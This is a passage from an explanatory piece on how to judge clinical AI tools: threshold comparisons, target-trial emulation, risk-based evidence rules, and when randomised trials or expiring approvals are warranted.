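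If a score automatically triggers treatment at a threshold, researchers can instead compare patients just above and just below it, as described earlier. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues argue that this can be nearly as reliable as a trial. The method works only if patients on either side of the threshold would otherwise have had similar outcomes, and if nothing else about their care changes at the same score.

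Target-trial emulation, which has been discussed for liver surgery, can remove some design errors from observational studies, but researchers still have to measure confounders. None of these methods is as convincing as randomisation when the effect is small, because a modest bias can be as large as the benefit. They are more useful when the expected effect is large, when the tool leaves most of care unchanged, or when a trial would need hundreds of thousands of patients.

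### Deciding which tools need a trial

Under many proposals, riskier tools need more evidence. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, says that clinical decision software may need randomised trials before hospitals can use it safely, while data from routine care can be enough for lower-risk systems. The FDA applies similar reasoning with its two measures, independence and the seriousness of an error.

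A tool's risk can sensibly guide its safety testing, but it is a poor indicator of whether the tool does any good. AI Consult leaves every decision to the clinical officer, and most of its red alerts were appropriate, yet a trial with more than 9,000 patients couldn't establish whether it helps them. A health system that judged tools by risk alone might pay for many that are harmless but achieve nothing.

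The case for a randomised trial is strongest when a tool changes treatment, no earlier trial shows that the new treatment is better for those patients, and the benefit depends on clinicians accepting the right advice. A learned vasopressor policy meets all three conditions, so even excellent results on past records shouldn't be enough to justify routine use. Software that measures ejection fraction for the same patients and decisions as before meets none of them. A new version of a mammography system is in between, and a comparison with the version already tested may be enough if radiologists use both in the same way.

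For tools in between, regulators could make authorisation temporary. Optometry Times (2025) quotes Dai's proposal to require human studies before sale or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". Hospitals could collect that evidence by rolling the tool out in random order, so that some patients would have it while investigators found out whether it helped. An expiry date would give manufacturers a reason to finish the study, which they lack once they can sell the product indefinitely.
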